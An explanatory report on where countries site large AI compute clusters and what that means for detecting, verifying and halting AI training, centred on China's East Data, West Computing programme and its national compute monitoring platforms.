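# Where countries put their large AI computing clusters, and what it means for oversight

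## Large compute clusters and what overseers need to know about them

A compute cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to work on the same job, usually in one building or on one campus. AI companies use clusters for training, which builds a model's abilities, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. The largest clusters need as much electricity as a city, so companies build them where they can get power, land and permits. As a result, clusters can be spread across a country or concentrated in a few remote regions.

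The location of computing clusters matters to overseers because clusters are easier to track than AI models. People can copy a model quickly and in secret, so many proposals for governing AI start from the cluster, which has an address, a builder, a power supply and a staff.

### What a cluster consists of

The basic part of a cluster is the AI chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a company's own design like Google's TPU. Chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking gear, and the servers are stacked in racks a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times what a rack in a non-AI data centre commonly uses, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove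 that much heat from so small a space, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it outdoors to evaporative cooling towers or to air-cooled chillers, large refrigeration units with fans on top.

Electrical equipment surrounds the racks. A substation brings in power from the grid, some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines, and rows of diesel generators provide backup power during an outage. Plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, a venture of Anthropic and Amazon, include 238 of these generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the cooling equipment, generators and substation, which all stand outdoors, together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image.

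Training is the main reason to put so many chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a standard method called data parallelism, in which a developer trains several copies of the model at once. Each copy works through its own share of the data and updates its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The copies then synchronise, and the next round starts from the combined result. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the chips alternate between computing and communicating about once a second. Slow links would leave expensive chips idle, and the equipment for very fast links has traditionally worked only within a single cluster.

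Inference is much less demanding than training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips can run a model efficiently, and that almost no data has to pass between such groups of chips.

A developer with a single site also needs only one set of permits and has fewer long network links that can fail. Being close to users matters little for language models. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a long answer. A company can therefore put a cluster far from any city if power is available there.

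### Units

Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. It adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips at the site, in 8-bit operations per second, and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak speed of one H100.

IT power is the electricity a data centre's computers can draw, including servers, switches and management machines. Facility power is all the electricity the data centre can draw, including for cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. A "one-gigawatt data centre" could therefore have one gigawatt for its computers, or as little as 0.7 gigawatts, with the rest going to overheads. For a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates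 that the whole facility at peak draws 2.44 times as much power as the GPUs, so the GPUs account for only about 41% of the total.

Both measures describe capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because machines sit idle or are down for maintenance.

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). They take the figure from the datasheet for Nvidia's H100 server, so it is close to IT power and excludes cooling. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s draw about 13 MW, or 16 to 18 MW including facility overheads.

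Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest sites by IT power as of November 2026. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas had 824 MW. For comparison, the same source gives San Diego's average draw as about 800 MW. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

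The conversion holds for the H100 but becomes less accurate for newer chips, which do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about 0.85 kilowatts each, compared with 1.3 for an actual H100. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. A rule that applies only above a fixed number of megawatts would therefore exempt more computing every year.

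A data centre is not always one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if they don't share a network.

### Finding a cluster, telling what it runs, and stopping it

To oversee a cluster, someone must be able to find it, tell whether it is training a model, and switch it off in an emergency. The overseer might be the operator's own government, another state, or an independent group such as a research institute. These overseers have very different access to the cluster.

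The home government can find large compute clusters most easily. Developers typically need building, water and air-quality permits, most want a grid connection, and the government can also require them to report their clusters. An independent group has to rely on public permits, company announcements and commercial satellite images, as Epoch AI does for its census.

A state monitoring another country's data centres may get no help from that country. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort detection methods by the cooperation each requires. Satellites need none, aircraft need access to the airspace, and electricity records need a willing utility. They judge that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that capacity has far more cooling equipment than most buildings with the same floor area. At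 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may well do better. It also holds only if nobody is trying to hide. They cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if an operator is trying to hide them. They estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may have no traceable owner, which caps the size of a hidden cluster, though at a very high level.

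Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic rules, because companies are less able to deceive than states, more inclined to obey the law, and more likely to have staff who would blow the whistle. Between rival states, they would rather track the chips themselves, starting at the factory. They argue that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in batches of 5,000, because each batch would draw only about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes.

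Nobody can tell from overhead images what a cluster is running. Even when Epoch AI has a good estimate of a site's capacity, it often does not know which company is using the chips or what share of them it uses. One site can also run many jobs at once.

Better answers require access to the machines or to the people who run them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that the operator's declared uses are genuine and checking that there are no undeclared ones. It lists six possible sources of evidence. Security features in the chips could log what the chips do, taps could copy the data that passes between them, and sensors could record physical traces such as power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that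 a passive power meter outside the operator's control can detect synchronous training.

A home government can order an operator to accept devices and inspectors. A foreign government needs an agreement first, and the operator has good reason to resist because a rival state is the party it least wants near its models and code. Of the six, Baker and colleagues single out intelligence work as something a state may be able to do without the other side's consent. They also expect that operators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done, so even two willing governments could not rely on them today.

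**Stopping.** Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) observe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities must know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. If all the chips are in one facility, the physical part of a shutdown is simple because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point.

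Legal authority is patchier. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Governments can sometimes use other laws. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages by July 1. The location of the chips made no difference because the order went to the company. But the order only cut off access to the models, a much weaker measure than shutting down a cluster, and it depended on the company complying even though it disputed the decision.

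A foreign government usually has no such power over the operator. It can press the home government through diplomacy or trade, or threaten force. In one strategy that Barnett and colleagues review, states threaten sabotage to deter each other from dangerous AI projects. An independent group cannot stop a project itself, but it can publish its findings for others to act on.

### Scattered sites and multi-site training

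People use "distributed" for two different arrangements. Scattered sites are data centres that work independently in different parts of a country. In multi-site training, one developer trains a single model across several of its own distant sites. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, and they expect the practice to become more common because it is hard to get enough power for the largest training runs in one place.

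A training run on 100,000 H100s at one site would draw 130 MW, and satellites could easily detect the site. Scher and Thiergart consider the same chips split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each, all below the 10 MW limit. An overseer who misses a few of these sites has lost track of only a few small clusters if each site runs separate jobs, but if they share a training run, an inspector could visit any one of them without seeing the full scale of the training. Satellite images might not distinguish the two cases, which differ in the data that moves between the sites and in who assigns the work.

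Splitting the run would make it less efficient, although newer training methods that synchronise less often reduce the loss. Scher and Thiergart use a 30% increase in cost as an illustration and judge it well within the budget of a state that wanted to break an agreement.

A multi-site run still has one developer in charge, so its home government could halt the whole run with one order if the developer obeys. A foreign state, or a home government whose order the developer refuses, would have to deal with every site. Decentralised training has no single developer in charge, because many parties contribute chips over the internet without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, as an example, but add that as of mid-2025 no project had become fully decentralised.

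### Remote and self-powered sites

Building a large data centre far from a city does little to hide it from satellites. Its rows of chillers may well be easier to spot on freshly cleared land than in an industrial district.

The power supply matters more. A site with behind-the-meter power uses electricity generated at or next to it, which never passes through the public grid's meter, so the utility can't record the load or cut it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. In the United States, however, it does not hide a large site well, because gas turbines require an air-quality permit, and Epoch AI finds that data centres that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually. Until they do, only the operator may be able to measure the supply or switch it off.

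### The assumption under test

Most proposals for monitoring AI training and enforcing limits on it assume that the most capable models are trained in centralised, identifiable data centres with large clusters of high-end chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states the assumption in roughly those terms. The assumption combines the claim that training these models requires a few large sites with the claim that large sites are easy to see, and either claim could be false even if the other is true.

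In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that relatively few large data centres currently hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. He expects hardware to spread unless governments intervene. He warns that even if large sites keep a high share of the chips, those elsewhere could become numerous enough for a large unmonitored run.

Forecasts about training across multiple sites differ. In late 2025 Epoch AI guessed that training at a single site would remain the norm for two years, because individual sites were growing fast enough. But it called this far from clear, since a developer with several sites can more easily use spare power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more sceptical position, that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if training across sites continues to scale.

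The assumption applies only to training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of a few GPUs.

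## China's East Data, West Computing programme

Since 2021 China's government has steered new data centres from the crowded cities of the east coast to inland provinces with spare land and electricity, under a programme called East Data, West Computing (东数西算). If the most capable models come from a few large sites, the programme could make those sites harder to monitor by spreading them across a very large country, or easier by concentrating them in a few known districts.

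### The plan

In 2022, 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a 2026 critique from a newsletter on Chinese technology. Sun Wei, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, explained the government's reasoning for the programme in an interview quoted in CGTN's *China plans to build 8 national computing hubs* (2022). Sun said that shortages of land and energy threatened the growth of data centres in the east, while the west had plenty of resources, especially renewable ones.

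The Chinese government set out the detailed rules in its May 2021 plan for a national network of computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. Four of the eight hubs cover regions with many users: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which have suitable climates and plenty of renewable energy. Officials wanted these four to handle less urgent work from across the country, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup storage. For work that needs quick answers, including video calls and AI inference, the plan limited network delay in principle to 20 milliseconds each way. Inside cities, it provided only for smaller data centres with even faster connections, for uses such as high-frequency trading.

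The plan, which officials wrote 18 months before the release of ChatGPT, does not mention AI training. Training was later considered suited to the west too. *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, lists training and cloud storage as work that can be done far from users.

In February 2022 four government agencies approved the full set of eight hubs and the ten "data-centre clusters" within them. "Cluster" here means a zone where many companies build data centres, so one zone can contain dozens of separate compute clusters. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence think tank, maps the ten zones, and Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes where they lie in relation to the big cities.

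| Hub | Zones | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Just north-west of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta; Wuhu | Qingpu, on the edge of Shanghai; a smaller city in Anhui province |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | North of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | A new district of Chengdu; several districts of Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | South-western hill country |
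| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Two parks, one near Hohhot and one at Ulanqab |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Loess plateau, north-west of Xi'an |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Ningxia |

Only the bottom four hubs are remote. The top three are in the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Chengdu-Chongqing is in the west, and China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* counts it as a western hub, but its two cities have more than 50 million people between them, according to ChinaTalk.

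The government also set energy-efficiency targets for the hubs, measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and losses add 20% to the computers' energy use. Chinese data centres averaged 1.5 in 2021, according to Hanso, and the 2022 requirements were below 1.25 in the east and below 1.2 in the west. BestHub, a technology site, also reports a target for servers to fill at least 65% of the racks.

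In July 2024 the Chinese government tightened the rules with the *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan for greener data centres. By the end of 2025, more than 60% of all new computing capacity was to go to the hub regions, and new data centres there were to get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. The Star reports that operators can meet the renewable target by buying certificates, so a high percentage doesn't prove that wind or solar plants physically supply a site.

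Provincial governments added their own incentives. The Gansu government's *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022) directs new data centres with 3,000 or more standard racks to Qingyang and bars cities and counties from offering land or tax concessions to new data centres elsewhere. The Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) similarly denies support to large projects outside the Horinger zone.

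A standard Chinese rack is rated at 2.5 kW, so the threshold in both provinces is about 7.5 MW, below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW minimum for reliable detection by satellite. Nearly every data centre in these provinces that is large enough to identify from space therefore has a financial reason to be in one designated zone.

### What the hubs built

Several of the zones are older than the programme. According to Sinocities, China Telecom started work on a data centre near Hohhot in 2011, Guizhou began trying to attract the industry in 2013, and Alibaba opened a large facility in Zhangjiakou in 2016. The programme gave these places national backing and helped create newer zones such as Qingyang and Zhongwei. Hanso reports that direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024.

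Chinese officials report capacity in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second, and use the term "intelligent computing" for the part built on AI chips. On these figures the remote hubs have grown very fast:

- Guizhou passed 150,000 petaflops in 2025, nearly three times its 2024 level, and had 50 data centres finished or under construction, CGTN reports.
- Qingyang had more than 100,000 petaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, about double the level of a year earlier. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*, also describe plans for a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips there, at a cost of 36.6 billion yuan.
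- Inner Mongolia had 126,000 petaflops in mid-2025, according to China Daily (2025). By May 2026 it had 315,000, about a seventh of the national total, according to Yuan and Guo (2026), in *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge*.

These totals are a poor guide to real capacity. A chip performs more calculations per second at lower numerical precision, and officials often don't state which precision they used. Hanso gives the national total for September 2024 as 268,000 petaflops at 32-bit precision. If Inner Mongolia's 315,000 was a seventh of the total in May 2026, the total had reached about 2.2 million. Construction alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in 20 months, so much of it probably comes from a switch to lower precision.

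Results against the other targets were mixed. Inner Mongolia reported that 84.57% of its data centres' electricity was green in mid-2025. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports that the national average PUE improved only from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of an earlier three-year efficiency plan.

The programme's clearest failure was low utilisation. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found only 34–41% of racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei zones were in use in 2025. Leasing a one-gigabit-per-second line cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which could make up 75% of the total cost of a computing job. Data sent east from Qingyang first travelled west to Lanzhou. Some centres had only ordinary processors and couldn't run jobs written for GPUs. Many western centres ended up storing data, and analysts began to call the programme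 "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found clients and installed equipment.

### ChinaTalk's objection

ChinaTalk argues that the programme mostly pushed capacity to the outskirts of cities that were already rich. The argument relies on a 2025 ranking of provinces by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, comes first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Of these ten, only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are among the four remote hubs.

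The NDRC's first argument for moving data centres west was that electricity can account for 70% of their operating costs. But operating costs exclude the building and the chips, which cost far more. ChinaTalk estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW site over three years.

Figures from Inner Mongolia support that estimate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the capital cost of a site with 221 MW of IT power at $8.4 billion. Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). At the higher price and a PUE of 1.2, electricity to run the site at full power for three years would cost roughly $360 million, about 4% of the capital cost.

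Sellers of capacity in Ulanqab claim larger savings. Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, quotes a saving of 5 billion yuan a year compared with other cities, and Caixin Global gives that figure for a one-gigawatt data centre. This is probably a best case, because such a site uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and power elsewhere would have to cost around 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour to produce that saving.

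ChinaTalk also points to problems with latency, skills and demand. A state-run trade newspaper reported in March 2026 that many eastern companies were reluctant to send their work west because of the delay. A 2021 survey found that 87.5% of data-centre workers were in north, east and south China. State media also described an "intelligent computing" centre more than 20 km outside a western city that had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30% of its installed server capacity. China had nearly 150 such centres in operation in late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction. ChinaTalk warns that poor provinces could be left with the debt. Guizhou already has one of the heaviest debt burdens in the country, and its wage growth over the past decade was the second lowest of any province, according to Taiwanese researchers interviewed by the news agency AFP.

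Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Latency hardly matters for language models, and Caixin Global puts the delay between Ulanqab and Beijing at 4 milliseconds. The survey of workers doesn't show a shortage in Inner Mongolia, because "North China" in Chinese statistics normally includes it, although most of the workers surveyed may well live around Beijing.

The cost argument also leaves out whether a company can get enough electricity. The Yangtze River Delta comes first in a ranking of data-centre locations by BloombergNEF (BNEF), an energy research firm, but BNEF expects energy quotas and high prices to limit its growth. The Star reports that in parts of China, building the grid connection takes longer than building the data centre. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips loses far more by leaving them idle for a year than it could save by using cheaper power. Wang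 Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that the industry's bottleneck had moved from processors to storage and then to electricity. On this account, companies go to Inner Mongolia mainly because power is available there, and the low price is a secondary benefit.

### Inner Mongolia in 2026

The CAICT ranking also predates most of the boom in Inner Mongolia. BNEF found in September 2026 that more than half of China's pipeline of data-centre projects is in the north and northwest, and it expects this region to have more computing capacity than any other by 2028.

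Much of the growth is in Ulanqab, a city of under two million people about 350 km north-west of Beijing. It had 56 data centres and 68,000 petaflops in early 2025, according to China Daily. By August 2026 it had 172,000 petaflops in operation, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Caixin Global counts 84 projects by the end of 2025, with a planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan. Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the city's data centres. It opened its first site there in 2020 and ran out of room when demand jumped in late 2023.

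Electricity use is a firmer measure of scale. Ulanqab's data services consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year before. That is an average of about 920 MW across all the city's data services, less than the capacity of the single New Carlisle site in Indiana.

Some of the planned sites are much larger than anything Ulanqab has now. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans a one-gigawatt data centre there and wants part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that it would use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. In August 2026 the region signed 12 projects worth 186 billion yuan with companies including ByteDance's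 cloud division. The same month Envision, a renewable energy company, opened a campus in Ulanqab with room for up to a million AI chips and a planned capacity of more than two gigawatts. Envision has not said how much power the campus uses today or which chips it will house.

Western China's record of half-empty centres is a good reason to treat announcements like these with caution. In the earlier wave, local governments built first and looked for customers afterwards, but the buyers now include AI developers and cloud companies that need the capacity themselves. Beijing also now requires national approval before construction of a large project can start, according to BNEF, to limit speculative and duplicate investment.

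National energy policy pushes in the same direction. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the five-year energy plan released in June 2026 treats computing as electricity demand for planners to connect to clean power. The largest data-centre zones are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar plants often have to cut their output (curtailment) because nobody can use the power. Ma concludes that the central government wants data centres to absorb this surplus.

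ChinaTalk and BNEF can both be right, since ChinaTalk describes where capacity was in 2025 and BNEF describes where it is growing. BNEF expects the north and northwest to have only about a third of the country's live capacity even in 2030. Ulanqab fits neither slogan well. It is too far from Beijing to be a suburb, but it is under two hours away by fast train and much closer than Gansu or Ningxia.

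### Power and computing capacity at two sites

Two large sites in Inner Mongolia show how little a site's power reveals about its computing capacity. The first is Huawei's own data centre in the Horinger zone near Hohhot, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) credits with 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The second is a campus in Ulanqab run by VNET, a Chinese data-centre operator, with 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing power by computing capacity gives the kilowatts behind each H100-equivalent:

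| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 actual H100s | 130 | 100,000 | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | about 1.1 million | about 0.85 |

Huawei Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only about 7% of its computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. If Horinger's chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, its 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

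The gap exists because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei's Ascend chips do fewer calculations per watt. Epoch AI thinks VNET's campus uses the Ascend 910C and Huawei's site uses a mixture of the 910C and the older 910B, which probably explains the difference between the two sites.

The ratio at one site can also change over time. Epoch AI projects that Huawei Horinger will have 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Power would roughly double, while computing capacity would rise by only 74%. The last projected building adds 135 MW and 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That figure is high because Epoch AI expects the building to use the Ascend 950, a new Huawei chip that does relatively few 8-bit operations per watt. An observer therefore can't assume that a site's next building will follow the general trend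 towards more efficient chips.

These ratios are all estimates. Epoch AI estimates power largely from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then converts it to computing capacity by assuming particular chips. It can only speculate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, owns and uses the chips at VNET's campus. If those chips were H100s, 221 MW would run about 170,000 of them. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same power would support the equivalent of 260,000 H100s. An estimate made without knowing the chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

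Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's campus equals about 120,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, a common measure for AI chips. That would be 70% of the official total for all of Ulanqab's data centres, which is hard to believe because Alibaba runs nearly half of them. Either the city counts differently or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

A regulatory threshold set in megawatts would therefore treat Chinese and American sites very differently. A site would reach a 100 MW threshold with about 48,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei Horinger's efficiency, but with nearly 120,000 at Colossus 2's.

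### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have a similar imbalance. Most of Japan's data centres are around Tokyo and Osaka, and most of South Korea's are around Seoul. Japan relies mainly on subsidies to correct this. Its industry ministry agreed to contribute up to 30 billion yen to a SoftBank data centre in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

South Korea also uses control over the grid. Since 2023 the state utility, KEPCO, has been able to refuse power to new users of 5 MW or more if they would endanger the grid's reliability. Under a law that took effect in June 2024, users of 10 MW or more in government-designated areas must first submit an assessment of their effect on the grid. Through these rules, the government learns about a large cluster before it is built. The rules discourage companies from building near Seoul but don't direct them to any particular place,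 whereas China names the zones where it wants large data centres.

### Gathered in new places

China's programme spreads computing across the country but concentrates it within each province. It added four remote hubs to a network that coastal cities had dominated, then gave developers of large projects in each hub a reason to build in the same zone. More than thirty data centres are in one industrial zone in Ulanqab, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*.

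The programme makes large clusters easier to find from abroad, because the names of the zones are public and satellites can return to the same few districts every month. Local officials also publicise projects to attract more investment. Epoch AI learned from a local government notice that Huawei completed the paperwork for a new building at Horinger around September 2026. A promotional release from Hohhot puts the 2025 electricity bill of one China Mobile data centre at 290 million yuan and the local price at 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which works out to an average draw of about 92 MW.

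Job advertisements can also reveal companies' plans. DeepSeek advertised for data-centre staff in Ulanqab in April 2026 (Xu, *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, 2026), more than three months before Bloomberg reported the size of the site. The jobs involved managing projects from start to finish, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Z.ai, another developer, had not disclosed the location of its one-gigawatt data centre when Oladimeji wrote about it at the end of July, but by September Bloomberg had placed it in the north or northwest.

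This publicity depends on officials and companies wanting attention. If Beijing began to treat the sites as sensitive, the notices and job advertisements could stop, and foreign observers would have to rely on satellite images. The images would still show the buildings and chillers, and a large site takes long enough to build that observers would probably spot it. Caixin Global reports that a modular data centre in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days, but VNET's first buildings took about a year from land clearing to operation.

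Some of China's computing capacity is outside the eight hubs. Shanxi, for example, is in CAICT's top ten but isn't part of any hub. In 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for about 30 data centres in China's western deserts with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. Bloomberg confirmed one construction site in Xinjiang, which is also outside the hubs, but it was unclear how the builders would get the chips despite US export controls. The Chongqing government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) supports clusters of 10,000 chips or more in Xinjiang that would supply computing to Chongqing, so an observer who looked only in Chongqing would miss part of its capacity.

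A site's location is weak evidence of whether it is training a model. Wang of Alibaba Cloud sees training moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near users, and VNET describes its Ulanqab campus as handling work related to training. But Ulanqab also calls itself the "capital of tokens", after the fragments of text that models read and write, and the projects signed in August include "token factories", which are built for inference. Ulanqab's short network delay to Beijing suits either use. Crowding makes training even harder to identify, because one company could link several neighbouring buildings for a single training run, and from above they would look the same as buildings that work separately.

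China's own government is in a much stronger position. It approves large projects, sets energy quotas and is building a national system for monitoring computing capacity. Sites in the same zone also tend to depend on the same regional grid, so the government could cut power to many of them through one grid company. This could become harder as more sites get their own supply. Some data centres near Hohhot already receive wind power over a dedicated 41 km line, and the 2026 energy plan promotes such direct connections. If a site could run on such a line alone, the authorities would also have to disconnect the wind farm to stop it.

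## China's national system for monitoring computing capacity

The Chinese government approves large data centres before companies build them, but an approval doesn't show how many chips a centre later installs or how heavily it uses them. Two government agencies are building separate systems to find out.

The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, is responsible for a national monitoring and dispatch platform. The platform collects data on computing capacity around the country, and the agency wants to use it to help send jobs to centres with room for them. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, hosts a test version. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) describes a live display there that covers the ten zones of the East Data, West Computing programme and some places outside the eight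 hubs.

By the end of March 2026, the platform covered 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million petaflops of intelligent computing, or about 72%, according to CGTN (2026). People's Daily repeated the figure in June. These totals are measured at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs roughly one petaflop, so the platform covered the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

Coverage has probably fallen since then. The platform had reached 1.45 million petaflops by late August, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), a business news report. The Chinese government put the national total at 2.185 million petaflops at the end of June. If the two figures are comparable, the platform covered about 66% of the country's capacity.

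The second system is the China Computing Power Platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Provinces run their own platforms and connect them to the national one. Ten had connected by August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*), and all 31 had by September 2026, according to Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency. In January 2026, MIIT told provinces and major computing companies to automate their monitoring by the end of the year so that it would have a single national ledger, its newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) reported. A connected province may still have data centres that don't report.

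MIIT also keeps a register of data centres. For the 2024 census, Shanghai's industry regulator (上海市经济信息化委, 2025) told operators to register every centre with more than 100 standard racks. At 2.5 kW a rack, that threshold is 250 kW, enough for about 190 H100s. It is one-fortieth of the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. If operators comply, the government therefore knows about many sites that a foreign observer would be unlikely to identify from space.

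### How detailed the data are

Officials describe the national platform's data only in general terms: where capacity is, how much work it has and how much of it is in use. A clearer picture comes from Xiamen, a city on the south-east coast, which published the technical specification for its own platform in November 2025. Under the Xiamen specification, each computing centre reports every day:

- the make, model and rated speed of every AI chip
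- the name, registration code and industry of every customer
- how much computing each customer rents, divided into Nvidia and Chinese chips
- how heavily each customer used its GPUs, their memory and the network in each hour of the day

Centres also submit the value, dates and intended use of each contract, with supporting files. An outside observer could learn almost none of this from satellite images or permits.

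Xiamen defines a centre's overall "usage rate" as the share of its capacity that customers have rented. A centre that has rented out half its chips reports 50%, even if the customers leave them idle. The hourly readings are a better measure of actual use.

The national platform could collect less data than Xiamen's, or collect it more often. A 2026 working draft from an e-commerce federation in Guangxi proposes recording each task's type and duration and reading processor loads at least once a minute. It cites a draft national guide for the monitoring and dispatch platform, but it is weak evidence of national practice because it is an unfinished trade-group document and its English title belongs to a standard on clinical examinations.

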